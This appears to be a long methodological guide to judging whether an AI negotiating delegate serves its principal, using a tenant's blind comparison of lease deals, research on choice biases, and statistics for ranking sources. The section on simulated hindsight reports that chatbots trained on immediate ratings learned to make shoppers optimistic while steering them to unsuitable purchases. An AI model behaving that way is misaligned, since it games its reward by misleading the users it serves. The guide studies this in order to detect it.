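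Hsee and colleagues tested how much knowing the range of possible scores helps people judge a score. They asked 294 students to rate an applicant's potential from 0 to 10, based on the applicant's score in an unfamiliar exam. Students who knew nothing about the exam gave an average of 5.13 to an applicant with 1,100 points and 5.84 to one with 1,400. Students who knew that these were the worst and best possible scores gave averages of 3.04 and 8.30.

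Some lease terms are hard to judge without a comparison. Suppose one lease limits rent increases to 5% a year and includes repainting, while another limits them to 3% and doesn't. A tenant who sees only the first will know that repainting is welcome but may not know whether 5% is high. Seeing the second lease makes it clear that 5% is the worse limit. The evaluator can help by adding the range for similar local leases to the page of common facts. That range should come from the market, because a range based on the leases in the comparison would reveal information about leases the tenant hasn't seen yet.

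#### What the other side gets

Seeing deals together can also change how much people care about fairness. Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992), in *Reversals of Preference in Allocation Decisions*, asked people to imagine a dispute with a neighbour over money from a vacant lot between their houses. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each $500. When people saw both settlements, 75% found the first more acceptable, but when they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher.

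For instance, a tenant who knows that the people downstairs pay $1,850 for an identical flat might find a $1,950 lease unfair when it is shown alone. But if it is shown with several more expensive leases, the same tenant might pick it because it is the cheapest.

Hsee and colleagues discuss two explanations for the neighbours' result and think both may contribute. They suggest that people can't easily tell whether $600 is a good settlement until they see the $500, in which case the comparison gives them useful information. The other explanation, which they attribute to Bazerman and other colleagues, is that people want equal treatment but feel they should attend to the money, and a direct choice makes it harder to do what they want. If that is right, a side-by-side comparison could hide the tenant's resentment of a lease they will have to live with.

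#### Which is closer to living with the deal

The tenant will live under one lease, with no others to compare it to. Hsee and colleagues illustrate the difference between comparing options and living with one using two pairs of loudspeakers, one ugly and one attractive. In the shop, a customer can hear that the ugly pair sounds slightly better, and buys it. At home there is nothing to compare the sound with, but the speakers are still ugly. Judging a lease alone is therefore closer to living with it, at least for terms that affect daily comfort.

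Rent is different, because the tenant pays an extra $40 every month whether or not they think about the alternatives. Judging each deal on its own can also lead to plain mistakes. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued 24 intact pieces above a set with the same 24, another 7 intact pieces and a few broken ones, but the preference reversed when people saw both sets. A tenant might similarly mark down a lease for including a shabby desk they could ignore.

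The evaluator can use both methods. The tenant first sees one lease and says whether they would accept it, then does the same for the others one at a time, and finally ranks them all side by side. Only the first answer is a fully separate judgment, since the tenant will compare each later lease with the ones they remember. With many principals, the evaluator can randomize which deal each person sees first and compare those first answers. If most people accept the delegate's deal when they see it first but few rank it highest, they would probably be content with it but could have had something they liked more.

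### How an extra lease can change the choice

A third option can change how people choose between two others, even if almost nobody wants it. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, showed this with decoys, which are clearly worse than one of the original options but not the other. A decoy tends to draw people towards the option that is clearly better than it.

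One of the tenant's original leases, A, could act as a decoy that makes C more appealing. C costs $60 a month less than A, starts on the same day and also lets the tenant leave after 12 months, so there is hardly any reason to choose A over C. But A isn't clearly worse than the delegate's lease, because A is shorter. An evaluator could make the delegate's lease more appealing in the same way by adding another 24-month lease, D, at a slightly higher rent.

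| | Monthly rent | Tenant can leave after | Clearly worse than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate's deal | $1,950 | 24 months | Neither A nor C |
| Alternative C | $1,990 | 12 months | Neither A nor D |
| Alternative A | $2,050 | 12 months | C |
| Alternative D | $1,980 | 24 months | Delegate's deal |

Huber and colleagues suggest several reasons for the effect. One is that a decoy can stretch the range of prices, so that a fixed difference looks smaller. C costs $40 more than the delegate's lease, but that may seem less important when A costs $100 more. Another is that comparing A with C is easy, whereas comparing either with the delegate's lease means weighing rent against flexibility. A tenant who wants to save effort may choose the winner of the easy comparison.

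In their experiment, 153 students chose among products such as cars, beers and televisions, each with two attributes. One car's share rose from 44% to 66% when the set included a decoy for it. The effect was much weaker when 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys. The favoured option's average share across all six kinds of product fell only from 56% to 53%, perhaps because many students repeated their earlier answers. *Deviations of rational choice* describes a simpler case, in which Simonson and Tversky offered people $6 or a nice pen. The nice pen's share rose from 36% to 46% when the offer also included a plain pen, which only 2% chose.

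#### Replications and failures

The decoy effect doesn't always appear. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 19 tests in which people could see, taste or otherwise judge at least one attribute without a number, and found the effect in none of them. When people chose between apartments based on floor area and a photograph of the view, adding a decoy raised the share of the apartment it was meant to help only from 43% to 48%, a difference that could easily be chance. For bottled water, the decoy significantly reduced the share of the brand it was meant to help, from 70% to 52%. Frederick and colleagues also failed to reproduce five earlier results with fairly realistic options, including two by Simonson and Tversky.

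But the effect did appear when everything was described in numbers. In one experiment, 507 people chose between a safe bet and a risky one. A decoy doubled the risky bet's share from 14% to 28% when people read the chances of winning as percentages, but the share barely moved when they saw the same chances as shaded parts of a wheel (24% against 26%). A second experiment, with 791 people and different bets, gave much the same result.

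A term sheet is mostly numbers, so an evaluator should expect decoys to work in it. In *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 2,293 people in the United States with six products, including apartments, and found that decoys had a robust effect. Its strength depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or graphics. Swapping the table's rows and columns made no clear difference, so doing the same to the term sheets probably won't solve the problem.

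These participants made 12 quick choices about products they weren't going to receive, and each product had only two scores. A tenant choosing a home for the next two years will probably read the terms more carefully and may have firm views about some of them, so the effect on real leases could be much smaller. There seems to be no direct test of this.

#### The pull of the middle option

An option can also gain support by being in the middle. Simonson described this compromise effect in 1989. If the tenant sees only C and the delegate's lease, C is the more expensive and more flexible one. If the evaluator adds the no-deal option, at $2,100 with the right to leave in any month, C falls between the other two on both rent and flexibility. Adding a cheaper 36-month lease instead would put the delegate's lease in the middle.

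The evaluator can still include the no-deal option. With many principals, the evaluator can test how much the extra options matter by randomly assigning people to see the delegate's lease and C alone, with A, with D, or with the no-deal option. If the split between the delegate's lease and C is about the same in every group, the extra options had little influence. A large shift would mean that any win rate depends on which alternatives the evaluator happened to include.

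With one tenant, the evaluator can ask them to compare the delegate's lease with C before showing anything else, and then ask for the full ranking. A tenant who prefers C both times didn't need to see A or the no-deal option to reach that preference. If the tenant's preference between the two leases changes, the leases are probably close, and the evaluator should report that instead of picking one answer. Showing the options in random order helps here as well as hiding which deal is the delegate's, because order affects how strongly a decoy works.

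### Stated reasons and repeated choices

Evaluators will usually want to ask the tenant why they chose C. The answers can be useful, but people are bad at knowing their own reasons, and sometimes don't notice when someone swaps the option they chose for another.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 people online to read pairs of AI-written responses and select the better one in each pair, a job that AI companies often pay for. Each person judged 20 pairs and explained ten of their choices on a separate page. For four of those ten, the page secretly showed the response they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." The page didn't identify the response by letter or show the other response for comparison.

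Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none of theirs. Many explained why the response they had rejected was better. One participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, they praised the other answer as specific and accurate, although it called Lucifer a planet.

The 91% probably overstates how many swaps people missed. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the written explanation clearly said that the person had not chosen that response. Some people who didn't mention a swap in their explanations described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, and some explanations matched the response the person had originally picked. In total, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. But an evaluator who read only the explanations would have missed nearly all of the swaps.

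A tenant's choice of lease may be firmer than the participants' choices were. The participants were judging strangers' conversations with an AI, had no stake in the result, and may have seen little difference between many of the responses. They agreed with the dataset's existing preference labels only 56.1% of the time. A tenant has to live with the result, and can probably remember whether they picked the lease at $1,950 or the one at $1,990. Wu compares the 91% with earlier experiments in which people missed 87% of swaps between photographs of faces and 67% of changes to their stated moral attitudes. The lower figure for moral attitudes suggests that people may hold on better to views they already had, though the experiments differed in other ways. Nobody appears to have tested swaps with negotiated deals, and a principal may well miss one in a minor clause they hardly considered.

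The evaluator should keep all the sheets in view while the tenant explains their choice, and should read the choice back with its terms: "You chose the 18-month lease at $1,990, with the right to leave after 12 months. Is that right?" This catches clerical errors, which may otherwise affect the tenant's later choices. Wu cites earlier work in which people who had accepted a false account of their choice later made choices that matched it.

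It's best to test the reasons the tenant gives, because people can be wrong about why they chose something. In an old experiment that Wu recalls, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. If the tenant says they chose C for its exit clause, the evaluator can check by changing one term at a time, as described earlier.

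Repeating a few comparisons also shows how firm the preferences are. The evaluator can show the delegate's lease and C again after some other questions, with new letters and in the opposite order. A tenant who changes their answer either finds the two leases nearly equal or wasn't paying attention. A tenant who gives the same answer twice may just be remembering it, so agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement. Secretly swapping the tenant's choice would be a stronger test, but it would mean deceiving them about a contract they are about to sign.

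### Making the answers count

In Project Deal, people's rankings did not affect which run was real, so a careless ranking had no consequences for them. Answers are more trustworthy when they affect what the principal gets.

The simplest way to make the tenant's ranking count is to promise them the lease they rank first. That gives them a good reason to choose their first option carefully but no reason to think about the rest. The draw described earlier is worse if it gives every lease the same chance, because the ranking then has no effect on the result. The evaluator needs a draw that gives higher-ranked leases a better chance.

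One method is to draw two of the five options at random and give the tenant whichever they ranked higher. The ten possible pairs are equally likely. The top-ranked option wins all four of its pairs, the second wins three, and so on.

| Rank | Option | Chance that the tenant gets it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alternative C | 40% |
| 2 | Delegate's deal | 30% |
| 3 | Alternative A | 20% |
| 4 | No-deal option | 10% |
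| 5 | Alternative B | 0% |

The tenant does best by ranking the options honestly. If they put two neighbouring options in the wrong order, their average loss is

loss = difference in chance × difference in value

According to the tenant's matching answer, the delegate's lease would have to be $50 a month cheaper to be as good as C. Swapping the two would move 10 percentage points of probability from C to the delegate's lease, costing the tenant an average of 0.10 × $50 = $5 a month. The penalty is small, and smaller still when two options are nearly equal, but the tenant gains nothing by answering falsely.

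The tenant also needs protection from leases they would refuse. If they had ranked the no-deal option second, the draw could still pick A and B, and they would get A. The evaluator can add a rule that the tenant stays put whenever the draw produces a lease ranked below the no-deal option. The tenant then has no incentive to order the leases below that option carefully, but they still have a reason to rank the option itself accurately, because they may miss a lease they wanted if they rank it too high or have to sign one they didn't want if they rank it too low.

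Even so, a 40% chance of getting their first choice is low for someone choosing a home. The evaluator can instead give the tenant their first choice nine times out of ten and use the draw of two options the rest of the time. This raises C's chance to 94%, with 3% for the delegate's lease, 2% for A and 1% for the no-deal option. The order of the lower ranks still affects the outcome, but only slightly.

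This works only if the landlord will honour every lease in the draw. A landlord who can back out afterwards might sign the delegate's lease but find a reason to refuse C. The tenant's real chances would then differ from those in the table, and a tenant who suspected this would have little reason to rank C honestly. Before the tenant ranks anything, the landlord should therefore commit in writing to sign, by a certain date, whichever lease is drawn. The landlord may want payment for keeping several offers open.

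No real landlord has offered the leases that come from a calculation or a simulated landlord, so they can't go into the draw unless the real landlord agrees to them. The evaluator can still include them in the ranking, but should tell the tenant that some of the leases are hypothetical and that the draw will use only the real ones, without saying which those are. As long as the tenant can't tell them apart, any lease might count, so the tenant has a reason to rank them all honestly.

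## When to ask

The tenant can compare the leases before the delegate negotiates, after it reaches agreement but before anyone signs, just after signing, or after some months in the flat. Later answers can draw on more knowledge. But once the tenant has lived under a lease, they know which one is real, so the comparison is no longer blind, and they have experience of only that one.

| Moment | What the tenant knows | Can the comparison be blind? | What the answer can change | Typical distortion |
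|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before negotiation | Their own plans, but no real offers | Yes, since the delegate has no deal yet | The delegate's instructions | Judging leases nobody will offer |
| After agreement, before signing | The terms of every lease | Yes | Which lease they sign | Wrong predictions about the future |
| Just after signing | Usually, which lease is theirs | Only if the delegate signed and nobody has told them | Little, unless they can withdraw | Justifying a choice already made |
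| After months | How one lease has worked out | No | Renewal and later negotiations | Judging the decision by its outcome |

### Before negotiation

Before the delegate contacts the landlord, the evaluator can invent a few leases and ask the tenant to choose among them. The tenant can't guess which lease is the delegate's, because the delegate hasn't negotiated one yet. The answers can't show whether the tenant endorses the delegate's lease either, but they can help the delegate negotiate a better one. If the tenant prefers an exit clause to a slightly lower rent, the delegate can ask the landlord for that clause from the start.

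The invented leases, like the alternative deals, should be ones a landlord could plausibly accept. Even realistic choices may not predict what the tenant will want once the offers are real. The Stanford students thought more highly of their university's plan while it was hypothetical, and Kersten and Mallory argue that some aims become relevant only during bargaining.

An evaluator testing how the delegate handles vague instructions should keep these answers from the delegate. They are still worth collecting, because a record of what the tenant wanted before seeing any offers will help explain a later change of mind.

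### After agreement, before signing

The best time for the main comparison is after the delegate has negotiated a lease but before anyone signs it. The tenant doesn't yet know which lease is the delegate's, and their answer can decide which one they sign if the landlord has promised to honour the others. A delegate with authority to sign could do so before the tenant has compared the leases, so the evaluator should instruct it to wait, though the landlord may not hold the flat for long.

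The main weakness is that the tenant has to predict the next two years. They may underestimate how likely they are to move, or how much they would mind being unable to. The delegate's report could make these predictions worse by making some futures seem likelier than they are, which is another reason for the tenant to judge the leases blind before reading it.

### Just after signing

In Project Deal, participants ranked their bundles after the delegates had closed the deals but before Anthropic revealed which run was real. An evaluator can use this timing only when the delegate signs the deal and nobody tells the principal which one is real until after the ranking. A tenant who signs a lease in person, for example, knows which lease is theirs and may come to like it more because they chose it.

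The psychologist Jack Brehm tested this tendency in 1956 with what is now called the free-choice experiment. People rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The second time, they usually rate the chosen item higher and the rejected one lower. The traditional explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having given up something good, which people reduce by deciding that it wasn't so good.

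*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) proved that this pattern would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings are imprecise, and a choice adds information about what someone wanted all along. Suppose the tenant rates C and the delegate's lease 5 each, then chooses C. They probably liked C slightly more from the beginning, but the first rating was too imprecise to show it. A second rating will therefore tend to put C higher, whether or not choosing it changed their preferences.

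An earlier experiment with four-year-olds, which Chen and Risen discuss, shows how misleading this can be. Children chose between two of three stickers that they had seemed to like equally, and then between the rejected sticker and the third one. They took the rejected sticker only 37% of the time. This looked like evidence that rejecting it had made them like it less, but children whose preferences never changed would take it only about a third of the time. If a child picks sticker X over Y, and Z is the third sticker, the child probably ranks them XYZ, XZY or ZXY, and Z comes above Y in two of those three orders.

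To measure this artefact, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice. Half the students chose between the prints they had first ranked 7th and 9th before doing the second ranking, and the other half chose afterwards. The researchers then calculated

spread = places the chosen print rose + places the rejected print fell

The spread averaged 2.20 for students who chose before the second ranking and 1.75 for those who chose after it. A choice can't affect a ranking that came earlier, so the 1.75 must come from the information in the choice. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would receive the print they chose, and the corresponding averages were 1.94 and 0.94 (p = 0.06).

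Later studies that correct for the artefact still find an effect, but a smaller one. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) combined four such studies and estimated the effect at 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis of uncorrected studies. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) estimated it at 0.40, using 43 corrected studies with 2,191 people.

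Some choices seem to have no effect on later preferences. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, offered people pairs of lotteries for real money. One lottery in each pair was plainly better, so the researchers could control which ones people took. People then chose between each of eight target lotteries from those pairs and a new one. Those who had taken the targets earlier chose them again 6.05 times out of 8 on average, and those who had rejected them chose them 6.02 times. With 586 people in the analysis, an effect of any practical size would probably have shown up. But dissonance theory predicts a change mainly when people give something up. The first choices in this study required no sacrifice, whereas the tenant gives up a lower rent by choosing C.

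An evaluator who asks just after the tenant has signed should therefore expect the tenant to rate the signed lease slightly higher than they otherwise would. The effect may be weaker if the delegate signed. In one experiment that Izuma and Murayama describe, people came to like holiday destinations more when they believed they had chosen them, but not when a computer had chosen at random. However, the evidence was statistically weak, and a tenant who decided to use a delegate may also want to justify that decision.

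It is also unclear how long the lift lasts. One study measured preferences again after three years, but Izuma and Murayama doubt that its control condition was suitable over such a long gap. If the lift fades quickly, a tenant's answer the day after signing could be less reliable than one given a few months later, at least in this respect.

### After months under the deal

The leases differ mainly in the rent and the freedom to leave. By November, the tenant knows whether the flat is cold and the neighbours are noisy, but those facts are the same under every lease. A tenant on the delegate's lease can still only imagine what having an exit clause would be like.

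The tenant knows which lease they are paying for, but they might not know who negotiated it if the lease was drawn at random from several and the evaluator kept its source hidden. With many principals, the evaluator could then compare the satisfaction of those living under delegates' deals with that of those living under other deals. The comparison would be fair only among principals whose deals depended on chance and not on their own rankings.

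Later events will also affect the tenant's opinion. Suppose they get a job in another city and have to keep paying for a flat they have left. They will probably say the delegate's lease was a bad deal. If the job never comes, they may call the same lease a good one, even though the delegate did the same thing.

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) tested whether people judge decisions by their results even when they know everything the decision maker knew. The researchers asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician performed a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. When the researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count,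 seven said no, but those seven still rated decisions higher when they turned out well.

The result also holds in a much larger sample. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave 692 people one version each of the heart case. When the physician had made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient had decided, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. The gap persisted among people who said that outcomes should not count. It was wider when the physician decided, which may be a problem for a delegate, since it also decides for somebody else. But the participants were only reading about a patient and were not affected by the outcome themselves.

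People's judgments of a decision also depend on how the options not taken turned out. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man chose a guaranteed $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision 15.1 on average if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. A tenant who hears that local rents have fallen may think worse of a two-year lease that was sensible when they signed it.

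Luck can affect whether people are willing to delegate again. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for both of them, and that each of them would win $20 if the card was red. After two wins, 18 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 5 became more willing and 20 became less willing, and the rest didn't change in either case. So if the evaluator asks tenants after a year whether they would use the delegate again, their answers will partly reflect how lucky they were.

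A bad outcome is sometimes evidence of a bad decision. Baron and Hershey accept this when the person judging doesn't know what the decision maker knew, and a tenant is often in that position. If the flat turns out to be damp and the record shows that the landlord had mentioned it to the delegate, the tenant has discovered a fault in the delegate's work. The job offer doesn't reveal a fault unless the delegate had reason to ask about the tenant's plans and failed to.

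Reminding the tenant of the original odds will only partly help. It may counter hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that an event was more predictable than it was. But Baron and Hershey's participants knew the probabilities and still judged decisions by their results, which is outcome bias. *Looking back on the London Olympics*, by Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, treats the two biases as independent effects.

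### Simulating hindsight

Ideally, the tenant would see how each lease might turn out while they can still choose and before they know who negotiated each one. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) presents a technique that could help, although it was designed for training chatbots. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. If people rate a conversation as soon as it ends, they are partly rating their expectations, which the chatbot has just influenced. Training then rewards the chatbot for making people optimistic, even when its advice is bad.

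Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation. In simplified form, they are

foresight value = Σ (chance the user gives each future after the conversation × its value to the user)

hindsight value = Σ (chance a separate model gives each future × its value to the user)

Both use the same preferences, and only the probabilities differ. The separate model doesn't see the conversation, so the chatbot can't raise the hindsight value by exaggerating. The model may still predict badly, but its mistakes won't depend on what the chatbot said.

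In the training procedure, a language model plays a shopper with a firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The shopper asks a chatbot about three products whose features only the chatbot can see, and then buys one or none. A language model also simulates the outcome, for instance that the television turns out to lack 8K resolution. The shopper gives feedback on the service only after this outcome.

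The researchers scored each purchase −1 if the product lacked the required feature, 0 if the shopper bought nothing, and up to 1 if the product was suitable, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable product's. When one small chatbot trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average purchase scored −0.71. When it trained with simulated hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and the average purchase scored 0.18. Purchases still scored 0.12 when the chatbot's own small model simulated the outcomes, although its simulations were less accurate, so even a rough simulation was much better than none.

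Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. Each person received a requirement, questioned one chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with simulated hindsight |
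|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returned the product) | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings were nearly identical, so an evaluator who collected only those would have missed that one chatbot misled many of its users while the other mostly served them well.

But the experiment tested shopping advice, not negotiated deals. People spent about five minutes on an imaginary purchase, with a requirement the researchers had chosen for them. They could also have learned from a checked term sheet, before buying, that the television lacked 8K resolution. The tenant can't learn from the lease whether the job will come, because nobody knows yet. The experiment included no uncertainty of this kind.

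Buyers also learned nothing about the products they hadn't bought. In one example from Liang and colleagues, a chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a $950 dishwasher as the only one with adjustable racks, although a $770 model had them too. A buyer would have been satisfied with the $950 dishwasher and never known about the cheaper one. To avoid this when comparing deals, the evaluator has to show what would happen under every lease, including those the tenant is unlikely to pick.

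There appears to be no published test of simulated hindsight on negotiated deals, and related work provides only modest encouragement. *From Control to Foresight* (2026) proposes that people preview several possible futures before an AI agent commits to an action, and illustrates the idea with scenarios. *Augur* (2026) reports a test in which four AI models judged product and policy decisions with and without a simulation of how people would react. The simulation didn't improve the models' answers enough to pass a preset threshold, which required an average gain of at least 6 percentage points. It helped most with decisions that the models found hard to judge from the title alone. If people are similar, simulated futures will help a tenant most with terms whose consequences they haven't thought through.

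### The same futures for every deal

The evaluator adapts the technique to leases by writing a set of possible futures and applying each one to every lease. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the tenant will get a job in another city within a year and leave the flat after 12 months. Under the delegate's lease, they would then owe rent until the landlord found a new tenant, which might take three months, whereas under C they could leave without paying any more. If they don't get the job, they will stay for 24 months, and the landlord will renew C at the same rent.

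| | Total rent with the job (3 futures in 10) | Total rent without the job (7 futures in 10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate's deal | $29,250 | $46,800 | $41,535 |
| Alternative C | $23,880 | $47,760 | $40,596 |

C saves the tenant $5,370 if the job comes and costs them $960 more if it doesn't. If p is the chance of the job, then

average saving from C = p × $5,370 − (1 − p) × $960

At 30%, the saving is $939. C is cheaper on average whenever the chance is above about 15%, so the tenant's estimate doesn't have to be exact.

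Using the same futures for both leases stops either source from getting credit for luck. If the evaluator drew a separate future for each lease, then 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7) the tenant would get the job in one future but not the other, and would be comparing different circumstances as well as different leases. Drawing a single future for both leases would fix that, but which lease looked cheaper would still depend on the draw.

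Even ten futures may be too few if the evaluator draws them at random. About 15% of the time, at most one of the ten would include the job, and the delegate's lease would look cheaper on average. When only one event is uncertain, it is better to show exactly three futures with the job and seven without.

The tenant then ranks the leases while looking at all ten futures, and doesn't have to follow the averages. A tenant with few savings might choose C mainly to avoid a bill of $5,850 for an empty flat, while another might realise that they would turn the job down.

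The choice of futures can also favour one source. Suppose local rents rose by $200 a month after 18 months, and the landlord raised C's rent by that much at renewal. C would then cost the tenant an extra $1,200 over the last six months, while the rent under the delegate's lease would stay fixed. A set of futures that included the job but left out rising rents would make C look better than it is. The evaluator should therefore list the events before seeing the delegate's deal, and the tenant should estimate the chance of a new job before seeing any leases. The delegate should have no part in either task.

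The futures should also cover the whole of the longest lease. If they stopped after 12 months, they would leave out the cost of abandoning the delegate's lease, which is the main reason to prefer C.

A detailed story about paying for an empty flat might influence the tenant more than a 30% chance warrants, so a line or two for each future is probably enough. The tenant can also rank the leases before and after seeing the futures, so the evaluator can see how much the futures changed the ranking.

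### Asking twice

The evaluator can also ask twice, for example blind in May, before the tenant signs, and again in November. The term sheets and questions should be the same both times, and the tenant shouldn't see their earlier answers before giving new ones.

Suppose the tenant preferred C in May and signed it, but says in November that they would rather have the delegate's lease. They may have learned something new, their wishes may have changed, or they may never have had a firm preference between the two.

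| Explanation | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| New information | Local rents are rising, so a rent fixed for two years is worth more | Ask what they have learned since May, and find out whether anyone could have known it then |
| Changed wishes | They have made friends nearby and no longer want to leave | Compare their priorities now with those they gave before the negotiation |
| Noise | They can't point to anything that has changed | Ask again a week or two later |

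If the tenant has learned something new, how it affects the first answer depends on who could have known it in May. If the landlord had told the delegate that rents were about to rise, the first comparison should have included that fact, and the tenant's first answer is less reliable because it didn't. If nobody could have known, the first answer is still a fair judgment of the leases as they stood. If the tenant's wishes have changed, both answers may have been right when the tenant gave them, and a later section discusses which should count. If the reversal is noise, neither answer should count for much.

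Reversals from noise can be common. In Chen and Risen's first experiment, 23% of students reversed the order of the prints they had ranked 7th and 9th when they ranked them again in the same session. Tenants may reverse their choice of lease less often, because they have more at stake and can compare definite figures. A tenant who said in May that C was worth $50 a month more to them is also less likely to switch by accident than one who saw almost no difference.

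With many principals, the evaluator can measure the noise by randomly assigning some to answer again after a week, before they sign anything, and the rest after six months. If 20% of the first group and 34% of the second reversed their preference, the extra 14 points would reflect what happened during those months, including the signing. Waiting a week makes people less likely to repeat an answer from memory, as many of Baron and Hershey's students said they had done. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes a test of outcome bias that also left a week between the two sets of answers.

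A switch to the delegate's lease is stronger evidence of a real change than a switch towards C would be. The tenant chose C and has been living under it, so any wish to justify that choice should make them like it more. The exception is when something has recently gone wrong under C, such as a steep rent increase at renewal, because the tenant may then be blaming the lease for bad luck.

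## How to analyse the answers

The tenant ranked C first and the delegate's lease second. The evaluator can learn what one tenant wants from that tenant's answers, but very little about how good the delegate is, because even an excellent delegate's deal will sometimes rank below an alternative. To judge the delegate, the evaluator needs answers from many principals, each comparing their own delegate's deal with alternatives, and a way to tell a real difference from luck.

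### What chance alone would produce

Suppose four equally good sources, including the delegate, each supply one lease. The delegate's lease will come first a quarter of the time, and its average rank will be 2.5. So the delegate hasn't necessarily failed if the tenant prefers another lease, and second place is about what an average delegate would get.

Luck also affects larger samples. If 40 principals each rank four deals from equally good sources, the delegate should come first about 10 times, but anything from 5 to 15 would be unremarkable. Its average rank could easily fall between 2.15 and 2.85.

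The baseline depends on how many alternatives there are and how the evaluator produced them. With nine alternatives instead of three, an equally good delegate comes first only one time in ten. If there is a single alternative, chosen as the best of ten attempts by an equally good source, the delegate's deal will beat it only one time in eleven. The evaluator should leave the no-deal option out of these calculations because it isn't an attempt at a good deal.

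### How many principals are enough

In Project Deal, 17 of 28 people ranked their Opus bundle above their Haiku bundle. Anthropic analysed this with a sign test, which counts how many people preferred each option but not how strongly they preferred it. If all 28 had chosen by coin toss, 17 or more would have picked Opus about 17% of the time, and 17 or more would have picked Haiku equally often. Adding these two probabilities gives the p-value of 0.345.

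An interval is more informative than the p-value, because it gives the range of true preferences that fit the data. The Wilson interval suits small samples. If p is the observed share, n is the number of people and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, then

centre = (p + z² ÷ 2n) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

For 17 of 28, p is 0.607, the centre is 0.594 and the half-width is 0.170, so the interval runs from about 42% to 76%. The true preference could slightly favour Haiku or favour Opus by three to one.

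The textbook interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), is less reliable here. If all ten principals preferred the delegate's deal, it would run from 100% to 100%, as if there were no doubt, while the Wilson interval would run from 72% to 100%. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) recommends Wilson's interval or a similar one for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reaches the same conclusion from simulated tests of language models, in which textbook 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 results.

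The evaluator should also calculate the trial's power, which is its chance of detecting a real preference, in advance. Suppose 60% of people like Project Deal's participants would prefer Opus's bundle. At least 20 of the 28 participants would have to choose it for a significant result, and that would happen only about 15% of the time. With 28 participants, the chance of detecting a preference reaches 80% only if about 76% or more of such people share it.

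NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives a formula for the number of people needed. The page is about defective products, but the formula works for any yes-or-no result. For a true preference of 60%, a 5% significance threshold and 80% power, it gives

N = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 194

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold, the 0.84 comes from the power, and the 0.1 is the difference between 60% and an even split. Because people can only be counted in whole numbers, a small correction adds 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10, more people.

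| True preference | People needed | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 803 |
| 60% | 194 | 204 |
| 70% | 47 | 52 |
| 80% | 20 | 23 |

Even if all 61 people who reached the ranking question had been able to contribute, Project Deal would still have been too small, with just under a one in three chance of detecting a 60% preference.

### Comparing more than two sources

A sign test handles two sources. For three or more, evaluators often use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each source a single strength. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous chatbots' answers, ranks AI models this way. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, write the model as

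chance that source i's deal beats source j's = πᵢ ÷ (πᵢ + πⱼ), where π = e^strength

Only the difference between two strengths matters. Equal strengths give a 50% chance, and a difference of 0.41 gives about 60%.

Suppose principals make 100 comparisons between each pair of three sources: the delegate, a second model and a human negotiator.

| Comparison | Invented result | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
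| Delegate against second model | 60 to 40 | 60.1 to 39.9 |
| Human against delegate | 52 to 48 | 52.0 to 48.0 |
| Human against second model | 62 to 38 | 62.0 to 38.0 |

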